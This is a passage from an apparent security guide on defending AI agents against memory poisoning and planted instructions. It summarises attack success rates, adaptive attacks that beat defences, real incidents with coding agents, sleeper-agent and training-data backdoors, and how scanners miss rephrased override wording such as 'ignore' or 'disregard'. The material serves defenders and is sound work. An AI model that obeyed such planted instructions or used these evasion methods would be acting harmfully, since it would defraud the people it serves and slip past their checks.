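| Patlan and colleagues on false memories | A false memory already in the prompt | No competing entries | Acting | 55.1% on the most advanced model |
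| Zou and colleagues | Text on a web page | No competing entries; the researchers supplied the poisoned record | Acting | 0% to 32.5% |
| *Hidden in Memory* | One document that the user opens | Ordinary memories | All three | 3% to 66% for actions in related tasks |
| Torres and colleagues | One email or invitation | A simulated working week | All three | About 60% |
| Zang and colleagues | One of three items that a tool returns | 1,000 ordinary memories | All three | 73.4% on a familiar kind of system |

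The first three rows measure only what an agent does once the corrupted data is in front of it. That is still useful to know, because attackers may be able to reach the data. Patlan and colleagues point out that some agents keep their context on users' own devices or with outside storage companies, and that a DeepSeek database containing chat histories was open to the public in January 2025. A dishonest employee might also have access. But if a builder has secured the store, 46% and 63% don't measure the danger from outsiders.

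The last three rows are a better guide to that danger, and the objections don't invalidate them. In all three studies, the attacker has no access to the store, and the store contains other memories. Zang and colleagues enlarged the store to 3,000 entries, and PipePoison still succeeded 59% to 69% of the time. Two other conditions reduced its success rate more. The rate was 34% to 39% when the agent retrieved only one memory at a time, and 47% to 52% when the planted item was one of ten that a tool returned.

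In the same test, Zang and colleagues measured lower success rates for the older attacks: 48% for MINJA, 36% for the sleeper attack and 32% for the attack from *When Agents Remember Too Much*, which had reached about 60% in its own study. A store of 1,000 memories is harder to attack than one working week of memories, and researchers who adapt rival attacks for a comparison have less reason to optimize them. It is reasonable to expect between a third and three quarters of well-made attacks to succeed against an undefended agent that saves freely and later gets a related task. The rate can be much lower for a cautious agent, as it was for Claude in *Hidden in Memory* and for OpenClaw on MPBench, where about 5% of attacks worked from start to finish.

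Even a 5% success rate is dangerous if the attacker can try repeatedly. If each of fifty emails had an independent 5% chance of success, the probability that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Real attempts aren't independent, since an agent that ignores one false email will probably ignore a similar one, but an attacker can vary the approach with almost no effort.

Zang and colleagues tested eight defences one at a time against PipePoison, which had succeeded 67% to 73% of the time without them:

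| Defence | Success rate with it in place |
|---|---|
| Filter for statistically unusual text | Little change |
| Llama Guard, a general safety filter | 59% to 63% |
| GPT-5.4 as a detector of memory manipulation | 51% to 57% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 53% to 61% |
| A-MemGuard, which compares several lines of reasoning | 51% to 57% |
| Labels that mark memories from tools as untrusted | 51% to 56% |
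| Finding and merging contradictory memories | 41% to 48% |
| Lower ranking for older memories | 49% to 66% |

The best result came from comparing memories with each other, which fits the Harland case, where a note with a new account number contradicts earlier notes with the old one. Zang and colleagues didn't combine the defences, so a builder who uses several may do better than 41%.

An attacker who knows the defences may also do better than PipePoison, which was designed without taking them into account. In *Hidden in Memory*, a carefully optimised warning reduced storage of planted memories about behaviour to 6.2% on Kimi K2.6, but an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, brought the rate back up to 64.6%. Torres and colleagues reduced their own attack's success rate to below 12% on three of their four models by screening memories both when the agent saved them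 and when it retrieved them. They didn't try an adaptive attack, so that figure may be optimistic.

All of these studies assume that the agent reads the planted content. An attacker can easily arrange this with an invoice inbox, but one who poisons an obscure web page may wait a long time for the right agent to visit. The success rates also count a bad recommendation the same as a harmful action. A builder still has to estimate how many attempts to expect and how much damage each success would do.

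### Whether more capable models resist better

In CrAIBench, models that completed more tasks without an attack also resisted prompt injection and false memories better, though the success of prompt injection declined much faster than that of false memories.

The later studies don't show a steady improvement. In *Hidden in Memory*, results varied widely by developer. With a memory tool that the model controlled, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored planted memories about actions in 6.5% of cases, while GPT-5.5 did so in 91.5%. Part of the difference came from the surrounding software, since GPT-5.5 stored fewer planted memories when the researchers gave it a set-up like Claude's or Gemini's. Claude kept much of its resistance under looser set-ups, which suggests that its training helped too. But Claude mostly resisted storing false memories, and it still acted on more than half of the relevant ones that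 were stored.

Zou and colleagues argue that more capable models are no safer. When the planted text was disguised as an urgent system message, GPT-5.2 followed it in 22.3% of cases and the smaller GPT-5-mini in 2.5%. Qwen3.5-122B never followed it, though it completed as many ordinary tasks as GPT-5.2. Even these two models completed only 17% of the tasks, so the test is a poor measure of capability, but its results do rule out the assumption that an upgrade makes an agent safer.

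An attack's low success rate can also be a sign that the agent is not very capable. In the tests by Torres and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B acted on planted memories least often. With one of the memory systems, it had trouble carrying out the user's request, and the attacker's instructions failed for the same reason. Fixing that weakness could make the agent more useful but also easier to exploit.

The newest models in these studies, such as GPT-5.5, date from the first half of 2026, and later ones may behave differently. Builders should test the exact combination of model and memory software they will deploy, and retest after changing either.

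### What has happened outside the laboratory

The clearest case of observed abuse is a form of marketing. In February 2026, Microsoft's Defender researchers reported that companies were planting recommendations in AI assistants' memories, a practice the researchers called AI recommendation poisoning. They found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies, typically behind website buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a prompt to summarise the page and also to remember the company as a trusted source.

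These were real businesses, and they needed no access to the memory of anyone's assistant. But Microsoft counted attempts, not how many assistants stored the recommendation or how many customers chose a worse product because of it. A purchasing agent affected this way could keep favoring one supplier even though nobody in the finance department had asked it to.

A more hostile case became public in October 2026. According to anoni.net's *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), the security company Forever Security described an instruction file in a Downloads folder that tried to make OpenAI's Codex install a malicious package. Trent (2026), in *The Downloads Folder as an Agent Kill Chain*, adds that the company's monitoring stopped the agent mid-session on a customer's computer. The attack therefore targeted an agent in real use, through a kind of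 file that people easily leave off a list of data sources. One intercepted session shows that someone is trying this method, but not how common it is.

A few days later, on 29 October, a tampered version of the Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours in the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor. An Anthropic employee cited in the anoni.net article said that the company's official channels were unaffected. Trent reports that the tampered extension installed a backdoor on developers' machines. This was also real abuse, but the attacker replaced part of the agent's software, not its planning data, so a scanner that reads documents and emails would not have detected it.

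None of these cases involves a payment agent and a false supplier record, but that is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare. A poisoned memory may take effect weeks after it arrives, and a company that sends money to the wrong account could easily record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud without checking the agent's notes.

Other widely reported cases are demonstrations. Cisco researchers carried out the attack on Claude Code's memory that they call MemoryTrap, and Anthropic has since closed that route. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes another demonstration, in which Mozilla's 0DIN security programme showed that a repository that looked clean could expose Claude Code to prompt injection and give an outsider control of the developer's machine. Such demonstrations prove that a product has a weakness, often before criminals use it, but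 they don't add to the count of victims.

Some recent research examines poisoning of the model itself. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) trained three small models from scratch to measure a related attack. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the largest model ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time when a trigger was present and otherwise behaved normally. The success rate rose with model size, but even the largest model had only 4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have.

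An attacker may not need to poison the training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent, and that advanced AI agents could find the edits. According to Kobie's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (2026), Microsoft hadn't seen anyone use the technique in the wild. A company that downloads its model needs to know where the file came from, because correct invoices and a clean memory won't help if someone has tampered with the model itself.

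Checking the origin of a file only helps if the software completes the check. In September 2026, the security company AIR Security disclosed a flaw called Plugin4Shell in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, explains that marketplaces had used a hash to tie each plugin to a reviewed version. The agents requested that version but never verified that the code they received matched it.

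## Checking where data came from and that it is unaltered

A hash can protect the purchasing agent only if the agent's software checks the data against it every time, which the agents' software in the Plugin4Shell case didn't do. The hash must also be one that an attacker couldn't have changed.

### A hash and its reference value

SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, turns data of any length into a 256-bit value. The same data always gives the same value. If an attacker changes the end of Harland's account number from 9026 to 4471, about half of the bits in the record's hash change, in a pattern the attacker can't control. Constructing two files with the same hash should also be practically impossible. Otherwise an attacker could submit a harmless file for approval and later replace it with a malicious one that has the same hash. Researchers have built such pairs for the older functions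 MD5 and SHA-1, so builders shouldn't use either.

To check a record, the software hashes the data x′ it has just received and compares the result with a reference value h from an earlier, trusted moment:

H(x′) = h

If the directory keeps each record's hash in the next column, anyone who can edit the record can edit the hash too. The hash therefore needs to be stored where the directory's editors can't change it. It also has to be computed before the attack. If the company computed its first hashes on Monday morning, after the account number had changed, every later check would pass.

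A hash depends on the exact bytes, so exporting the directory with its columns in a different order changes the hash even though the facts are the same. To avoid false alarms, the builder chooses one exact form for each record, including the character encoding, field order and date format, and always hashes that form.

### Authentication codes and signatures

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that a program computes from the data x and a secret key K. The program that writes the data computes t = MAC(K, x), and the program that reads it repeats the calculation with the same key and compares the result with t. The tag can be stored next to the record, because an attacker who alters the record can't compute a matching tag without the key.

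A MAC works well for the agent's stored plan. The plan injection attacks described earlier depended on write access to the plan. The agent's software can compute a new tag whenever it saves the plan and check the tag whenever it loads the plan, which exposes edits made outside the software. The check doesn't detect a false step that the planner itself adds after reading a poisoned document.

Checking a tag requires the same key as making one. If the purchasing agent held the key to verify directory records, an attacker who took control of the agent could forge them. If all the clerks share a key, the tag doesn't show which of them approved a change.

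A digital signature avoids both problems by using a pair of keys. The signer computes a signature with a private key, and others check it with the matching public key, which can't produce signatures. The agent's software can therefore check records without being able to approve them, and each clerk can have their own private key. The company also needs to know who owns each public key, which a service called a certificate authority usually confirms. An attacker who can add their own key to the trusted list can sign false records that the software will accept.

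A signature still verifies after the record it covers is out of date. Suppose Harland closes one bank account and opens another. Someone could put the old record back with its genuine signature, and the check would pass. To prevent this, the signed data should include the supplier's identifier, a version number and an expiry date, and the software should refuse any version older than the latest it has seen.

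### One signature for a million documents

A company with a large document store could sign a list of all the documents' hashes. For a million documents the list would take up 32 megabytes, and anyone who wanted to check a single document would need all of it. A Merkle tree makes the check much smaller by hashing the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. With four documents whose hashes are h₁ to h₄, the calculation is:

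a = H(h₁, h₂)

b = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(a, b)

The company signs only the root. To prove that the third document belongs to the signed collection, the store sends the document along with h₄ and a. The checker hashes the document to get h₃, combines h₃ with h₄ to get b, combines a with b, and compares the result with the signed root. If even one character of the document has changed, the result won't match. An attacker would have to break the hash function to find false values of h₄ and a that would hide the change.

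Each level of the tree halves the number of hashes, so a proof for one document in a collection of n needs log₂ n hashes, rounded up. For about a million documents (2²⁰), that is 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Doubling the collection adds one hash. Checking the proof also requires knowing whether each hash goes on the left or the right, which takes another 20 bits.

The tree can also locate a change. If the roots of two copies differ, an investigator can follow the differing branch down to the altered document in 20 steps. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (Ali, 2026) arranges the tree by the columns and rows of a table. With this arrangement, a finance clerk could see that the account number in row 212 had changed, whereas systems that cut a file into fixed-size chunks can show only which chunk changed. Ali also publishes the roots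 on a public blockchain so that no single party controls them. A company protecting its own directory could get most of that benefit from a log run by a different department.

A proof of membership doesn't show that the agent received every document it needed. If an attacker keeps a policy page out of the search results, the proofs for all the other pages remain valid.

### Image datasets that changed after publication

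Large image datasets such as LAION-400M are often just lists of web addresses with captions. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage publishers from distributing the images, so each user downloads them from the original sites, perhaps years later. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that some of the sites' domain names had expired, so an attacker could buy them and serve different images from the listed addresses.

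Carlini and colleagues estimated that controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, would have cost $60. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the newest datasets and more than 0.6% of one of the oldest, although the paper's text and table give slightly different ranges. A much smaller share was enough to do harm when the researchers trained a model on their own copy of LAION-400M. With 1,000 poisoned images, 0.00025% of the total, they got the model to misclassify a chosen image in 60% of attempts.

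They also bought some of the expired domains to find out whether anyone still downloaded the datasets, and logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They served no images and found no sign that anyone had already used the attack.

Hashes can keep altered images out of a dataset that is distributed as a list of links. The publisher records each image's SHA-256 hash when compiling the list, and the download program discards any image that no longer matches. Two old face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already came with hashes, but when Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each, only one script per dataset could check them. After they warned the maintainers, six datasets added hashes of their images.

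Strict checking can discard a lot of harmless data. One dataset had 3.3 million images in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of them were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Resizing an image or saving it in another format changes its hash, so a strict check would have discarded 62% of the available images, most or all of them harmless. A perceptual hash, which changes little when an image looks much the same, would tolerate such edits, but an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until it passes that check too.

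Wikipedia has a different weakness because it publishes snapshots on a predictable schedule. Someone can insert a false statement shortly before the snapshot program reaches an article, and the statement stays in the snapshot even if an editor removes it from the live page minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way if Wikipedia didn't block the accounts involved. Hashing the snapshot would not help, because the false statement was already in it when it was first published.

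They estimate that holding each snapshot for a day instead of five minutes, and applying trusted editors' corrections before release, would remove 90% of bad edits, up from 50%. A company could likewise wait a day or two before letting its agent use a new account number, to give the real supplier or a colleague time to object.

The study concerned training data, but an agent that reads live sources can also receive a different version from the one somebody checked. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a malicious tool server presented a harmless instruction at installation and replaced it after its second use. The new instruction got the agent to expose the user's WhatsApp messages. A hash check at installation would have passed, so the software has to compare the hash again whenever it loads the tool description.

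Authenticating the website would not have protected the image datasets, because Carlini and colleagues obtained valid security certificates for the domains they had bought. A certificate shows who controls a domain name today, and that may not be the person the builder originally trusted.

### What official guidance asks for

The main official advice on these tools is *AI Data Security*, which NSA (2025) published that May with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It advises organisations to record where data came from and the path it takes through an AI system. The record should be a signed, append-only database, meaning that people can add entries but not alter or remove them.

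The agencies also recommend checksums and cryptographic hashes to detect changes in storage or transit. A simple checksum finds accidental damage, but an attacker can often alter the data without changing the checksum, so only a cryptographic hash protects against tampering. The organisation should sign the original data, and anyone who revises it should sign their revision. They prefer signature methods that could withstand an attack by a quantum computer.

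Their advice on trusted infrastructure includes a Zero Trust network, which authenticates requests even when they come from inside the organisation, and secure enclaves, which are isolated environments that protect data while software is working on it.

The guidance covers data for operating AI systems, but its most specific instructions are about training. For example, if the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the organisation should abort the run and audit the database. Training can usually wait, but the purchasing agent has invoices to pay every Monday, so the company must decide in advance which payments can continue during an audit.

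The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) and agencies from seven other countries warn in their guidance on AI supply chains that hashes and signatures show only whether data matches its source, so they won't reveal changes made before publication. The agencies recommend keeping external data on an isolated system until it has passed security tests.

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which recommends giving each agent its own identity and keys, signing authorised commands, and checking the integrity of task definitions and constraints. For the purchasing agent, the task definitions and constraints would include the standing instruction to pay invoices that are due and the £20,000 limit.

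MCP needs extra protection because it relies on the encrypted connection and doesn't check the integrity of its own messages. NSA recommends signing the messages, giving them expiry times and protecting against replayed copies. It also advises logging every tool call, where possible with a hash of the result, so that investigators can establish what the agent received.

NIST, the US standards institute, plans to publish more detailed controls. Its *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) lists a volume on single agents and groups of agents, and the whole series is due to be final in 2027 if resources allow. The existing guidance doesn't measure how much each control reduces successful attacks, so a builder should treat it as expert advice and test the controls separately.

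### A procedure for the purchasing agent

The company would start with the supplier directory and take five steps:

1. Authenticate the source. Clerks log in under their own names, and the directory and the agent's software identify themselves to each other with certificates. For an email, the mail server can check the sending domain's signature. This shows that the message came through Harland's domain, but not that its sender is entitled to change Harland's bank details.
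2. Record provenance. For each record, a log stores the source, the time of arrival, the person who submitted it, the person who approved it, the version it replaced and the evidence for the change. Neither the clerks nor the agent can edit earlier entries.
3. Hash the data on arrival, before any program converts it. An invoice usually arrives as a PDF, and software extracts its text for the model, including any text too pale for a person to see. The company should keep a hash of the original file and another of the extracted text, and record that the text came from that file.
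4. Sign the approved collection. Once a reviewer has accepted the changes, a separate signing service signs a list of the records' identifiers and hashes, together with a version number and an expiry date.
5. Check again on retrieval. Software between the directory and the planner hashes the exact text it is about to put into the prompt and compares it with the signed list. It must not check one copy and then fetch another. The payment tool does the same with the record from which it takes the account number.

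With 400 suppliers, the hashes in the signed list would take 12.8 kilobytes, so the directory doesn't need a Merkle tree. A store with a million pages would benefit from one. Computing the hashes takes negligible time in either case, and most of the effort is the reviewer's work.

Nobody approves invoice emails in advance, but hashing each one on arrival can still show whether the stored copy has changed since. The invoice remains untrusted even if the hash matches.

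Live web pages need a different approach because most changes to them are legitimate. If the agent only needs a reference document, such as a courier's terms of service, the company can approve one copy and have the agent read that instead of the live page. The agent keeps using that version until someone approves an update. The approved copy must be the one the reviewer saw, since a website can send different content to a person's browser and to an agent. If the agent needs current information, such as a delivery status, a fixed hash is useless, but the company can authenticate the site and restrict which decisions the page may influence.

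### When a check fails

If a record doesn't match, the software should withhold it from the planner and stop any payment that depends on it. It shouldn't pass the record on with a warning, because warnings only partly reduced attack success rates in the experiments described earlier. It also shouldn't use an unverified copy from another source instead. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents stop by default in uncertain situations and refer the matter to a person.

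That person should save both versions, find out which field changed and look for the change in the provenance log. The change may be innocent. If a clerk updated a supplier's postal address without submitting the change for approval, a reviewer can check the new address and sign the record. Nobody should clear the alarm just by computing a new reference hash from the record, because that would approve whatever an attacker had written.

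If nobody can explain the change, the company should treat it as an attack and check the other records and anything the agent wrote after reading the altered one. If the signature on the whole list is invalid, the company has no trusted reference for any record in the directory. The agent should then make no payments until an audit is complete, much as the NSA recommends for training databases.

Strict checking lets an attacker delay a payment by damaging a record. If the entire directory has a single hash, one mistyped address could stop every payment. Hashing each record separately limits the disruption to one supplier.

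### Keeping the agent away from the signing keys

The agent's software needs only public keys to check the directory. The private keys belong on a separate system, such as a signing service or a hardware device that makes signatures without releasing the key. RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks* suggests storing keys and other credentials in a dedicated vault, such as Azure Key Vault or HashiCorp Vault.

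Keeping the private key in a vault isn't enough if the agent can request signatures from it. An attacker who controlled the agent could get a false account number signed even though the agent never sees the key. The signing service should therefore accept requests only from an authenticated reviewer, and should show that person the actual change, with the old and new account numbers side by side.

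The agent must not be able to alter the list of trusted public keys or the program that checks signatures. This is especially important for coding agents, which can often edit files and run commands on the machine where they work. If the checking program runs under the same user account as the agent, a planted instruction could get the agent to switch it off, so the program should run under a different account or on a different machine. The log needs the same protection, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents have no write access to logs.

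The purchasing agent may still need its own private key, for instance to sign messages to the warehouse's agent. A signature made with that key should count only as proof that the message came from the purchasing agent. The directory's checking software should reject it as approval of a supplier record.

Keys also get stolen, particularly when organisations share them between agents or never replace them. If someone steals a clerk's key, the company has to cancel it and recheck everything signed with it since the theft. The company can identify those records from the provenance log if the log records when each signature arrived. The dates inside the records aren't reliable for this, because the thief can write any date.

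### Text, embeddings and index entries

A wiki search often matches pages by meaning instead of exact words. An embedding model converts each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same with the agent's query. The search returns the pages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Large systems avoid comparing the query with every page by using an index that groups or links similar embeddings.

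A signature on a page's text does not cover the data that the search database holds for that page, such as its embedding. An attacker who can write to the search database but not to the wiki could take the page that requires account numbers to come from the directory and replace its embedding with one suited to a page about parking permits. A search for payment rules would then no longer find the page, although its text and signature would be intact.

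| What the attacker changes | Effect on the agent | Check that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The text of a page | Reads a false rule | Hash or signature of the text |
| The page's embedding | Finds the page in the wrong searches, or never | Recompute the embedding from the verified text |
| The index entry that ties an embedding to a page | Gets the wrong page from the right search | Sign the page's identifier, text hash and embedding together |
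| The links between embeddings in the index | Never reaches the page | Compare sample searches with a search of every embedding |

*Signed but Steerable* (2026) points out that a signature identifies who wrote a stored embedding, and that recomputing the embedding shows whether it matches the text. An insider or a compromised program with a valid key could sign an embedding that doesn't belong to its page, and only recomputing it would reveal the mismatch.

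The same embedding model can give slightly different numbers on different machines, so an exact comparison may reject genuine entries. The method in *Signed but Steerable* compares codes, the compact form in which a database stores embeddings, and puts ambiguous codes into a standard form. It rejected no genuine embedding in the samples tested. The paper recommends checking when a page enters the database, when one site copies entries from another, and periodically in the background. Each check takes as much computation as generating the embedding again. The builder must also record which version of the embedding model the company used, because a different version will produce different numbers.

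Recomputation can also verify which group an embedding belongs to in the index. It doesn't work for an index that links embeddings in a graph, because the text alone doesn't determine those links. The experiments used only flat indexes, which compare the query with every entry and have no links to corrupt. For a graph index, a builder can sign the finished file and check it before loading, then run some sample queries both through the index and against every embedding. A graph search is approximate and will miss a few pages, so the warning sign is an important page that the full search finds but the index keeps missing.

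The payment tool doesn't need to search the supplier directory by meaning. If it looks up Harland by supplier number, no embedding can change which record it finds.

### False records with valid signatures

The procedure would not stop the forged letter from a supplier described earlier if both the clerk and the reviewer believed it. NSA acknowledges a similar limit for content credentials, which are signed information about a media file's origin and edits. They can't by themselves establish whether the content is true.

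The signer may also be a machine under someone else's control. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a procurement agent with broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then modifies contracts and approves payments through it. The audit logs look legitimate because the trusted agent carries out these actions, and signatures from the agent's own key would look legitimate for the same reason.

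The provenance log can reduce the chance of a loss when a clerk is deceived. The signing service could refuse to sign any new account number until the log records both a phone call to the supplier confirming it and a second person's approval.

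## Scanning incoming data for planted instructions

Nobody at the company approves invoice emails before they arrive, so the company has to scan each one for planted instructions before the planner reads it.

A full scan has five checks, arranged roughly from cheap to expensive, followed by a decision to pass, clean, quarantine or reject the item.

| Check | What it catches | What it costs | What it misses |
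|---|---|---|---|
| Convert the file to the text the model will receive | Differences between the page people see and the text the agent reads | One conversion per file | Instructions in plain view |
| Expose or remove hidden content | White type, invisible characters, metadata | Little computing; some damage to legitimate text | Instructions in plain view |
| Match known patterns | The wording of published attacks | Almost nothing | New wording, other languages |
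| Run a trained classifier | Attacks that resemble its training examples | A small model run on every item | Mild wording, unfamiliar formats |
| Ask a separate model to judge | Instructions that don't belong to the user's task | About a second per item | Text written to mislead the judge |

### The text the model receives

When an invoice arrives as a PDF, a clerk sees the page, but the agent gets whatever text a parser extracts from the file. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of instructions hidden in PDFs, points out that the extracted text may matter more for security than the visible page, because it determines what enters the prompt. The problem is older than language models. An earlier attack, PDF Mirage, used files that showed one text to human readers and gave another to online services.

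Parsers also differ. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) describes test files that produce different text in different parsers, and shows that the output can reveal which parser a service probably uses. If the scanner and the agent use different parsers, the scanner may examine a clean version while the agent reads the contaminated one. To avoid this, the software should convert each file once, scan the result and give the planner exactly that text.

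*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of planted instructions on live websites, classifies them by location, including page elements, comments, metadata and the headers a server sends with each page. An agent receives the comments if it reads the raw page source, but not if its browsing tool passes on only the displayed text. The builder therefore needs to know what the tool returns before deciding what to scan.

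### Hidden text and invisible characters

*PhantomLint* (2025) lists several ways to hide text in a document, such as matching its colour to the background, placing it outside the visible page or making it fully transparent. On live websites, the study of planted instructions found elements shrunk to a pixel or less more often than elements with their display switched off. Because there are so many methods, *PhantomLint* recommends detection that doesn't depend on any particular one. For example, software can turn the page into an image, read it with optical character recognition and compare the result with the extracted text. Words that appear only in the extracted text deserve a closer look, though some will be harmless, such as image descriptions for blind readers.

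Invisible characters are harder to notice because they are part of the text itself. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters that control layout and display nothing. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a data file, and found 130 that left no visible trace, though other programs may display some of them. According to *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), the software that splits text into tokens for a language model keeps certain invisible characters as separate tokens, so the model can receive a whole sentence that a person can't see.

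Software can delete these characters, but some have legitimate uses. Persian spelling uses one, and another joins the parts of some emoji. A company that expects invoices in English can safely remove almost all of these characters, and should flag any invoice that contains a long run of them, because such runs rarely have an innocent explanation. This step, called normalisation, also replaces lookalike letters, such as a Cyrillic "а" in an English word, with the ordinary ones.

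*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark based on social media and similar web content, found that models followed planted instructions less often when the page code was cleaned and the characters were normalised. It also warns that cleaning may cause searches to miss some relevant pages. The scanner should keep a record of whatever it removes, because a hidden sentence in an invoice is evidence about the sender.

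### Known wording

Once the text is in a standard form, a program can search it for phrases from published attacks. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) tested a filter that splits text into sentences and paragraphs and drops any that match a list of phrases and patterns. The filter needs almost no computing. Across 17 types of planted instruction and six models, it reduced the rate at which models obeyed the instructions from 87.7% to 12.6% without deleting any clean text.

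The gain depends on attackers using wording that the list covers. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tested a filter for tool descriptions against eight attack techniques. The filter caught the four that gave overt commands in plain text and missed the other four. Two presented the instruction as a configuration setting, one used invisible characters, and one relied on a clash between tool names and needed no instruction.

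A cruder filter deletes trigger words such as "ignore", or the sentences that contain them. But a supplier might write to the purchasing agent, "Please ignore invoice 1182, which we sent by mistake." If the filter deletes the word, the message begins "Please invoice 1182". If it deletes the sentence, the agent may pay an invoice that the supplier has withdrawn. An attacker can also avoid the filter by writing "disregard", using another language or describing the instruction as company procedure. It is safer to treat a trigger word as one reason among several to check the message more closely.

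Rules aimed at a particular fraud can be more useful. *SPILLWAY* (2026) describes a defence that rewrites tool outputs without calling a model. It replaces text that addresses the agent about its task or dictates a tool call. It also replaces any claim that a payee's account has changed, along with the new account number. That rule would keep a forged notice about Harland's bank details from the planner, but it would also hide a genuine one, so the software should send the original to a clerk. Another rule removes the template that a benchmark uses for its attacks, so a good score on that benchmark would overstate how well the defence handles other wording.

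### Classifiers that score a passage

A classifier for planted instructions is usually a small language model trained on examples of clean and contaminated text. It scores each passage between 0 and 1, and the software flags any passage that scores above a threshold, often 0.5.

Developers commonly compare classifiers by their scores on public benchmarks. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) examined whether those scores predict performance inside an agent. Liu tested fifteen detectors on the records, lists and confirmations that agents' tools return. These outputs came from simulated tasks in AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, office work and messaging, and τ-bench, which covers customer service. Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task with no attack present, which guaranteed clean outputs, then planted instructions and ran the same calls again. Any output that changed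 counted as contaminated. The comparison also included BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code.

In these selected results, the two false-alarm columns use each detector's default threshold, while the detection rates use a threshold at which the detector flags 1% of clean text.

| Detector | Clean AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
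|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

A builder who chose by BIPIA scores would pick PIGuard, which would stop more than half of the AgentDojo tasks when no attack was under way. It gave its maximum score to a tool's message that a password had been updated. PIGuard scored high on BIPIA because its training data included 1,116 items from that benchmark. The training data also included 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu used in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. When those texts appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard detected them slightly less often than the texts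 it had not been trained on (52.1% against 55.8%). Horizon-Labs shared no training data with any of the benchmarks, but it had been trained on text resembling tool outputs. A detector seems to work on text in the form it was trained on, and training on the attacker's exact words helps much less.

The detectors ranked similarly by false alarms on the two agent benchmarks, but not by detection. Conveniently, a builder can measure false alarms by running a detector over last month's tool outputs. The text's format also affects the results. Removing the field names from AgentDojo records cut PIGuard's false alarms from 20.0% to 6.7% with almost no loss of detection at the default threshold. At the stricter threshold, however, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of attacks.

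Liu's detection rates are upper bounds, because Liu used fixed attacks and set each threshold on the same clean text used in the test. Except for PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, no detector caught more than 39% of the instructions to do something harmless but unrelated to the user's task.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) also found that scanners can miss mildly worded instructions. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model gave a politely worded planted instruction a score of 0.001 by itself and 0.005 inside a document. Surrounding an instruction with coherent, harmless text pushed its ProtectAI v2 score towards zero, while meaningless filler of the same length raised it. A scanner may therefore miss a single planted line in a genuine-looking invoice.

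Long documents are also harder to scan, because many classifiers read only 512 tokens at a time and the software has to split the text into segments. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested detectors on segments of different sizes and found none that kept both misses and false alarms low at every size.

Some companies use a probe, a very small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity instead of the text. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that Anthropic runs probes on tool outputs in many of its products. It also warns that a probe can succeed on the usual training data by learning the position, length or formatting of contaminated text, and will then raise false alarms on harmless text with the same features. A probe or classifier used as a first filter sends what it flags to a slower check instead of blocking it, so each false alarm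 leads to one extra run of that check.

### Asking a second model

The slower check is usually a language model, which takes about a second per item. In *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025), the software puts an instruction before the passage telling the model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the model repeats the key, the passage is probably clean; otherwise, something in the passage has diverted it. The researchers trained the model to be unusually easy to divert, so that it would react even to attacks designed to evade it.

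DataSentinel was tested with seven tasks for the application, nine for the attacker and nine kinds of attack. Its false alarm rate was close to zero, and it never missed more than 7% of attacks. It was less effective when the attacker's task was the same kind as the user's, because the attacker may then succeed with misleading data alone, without planting an instruction.

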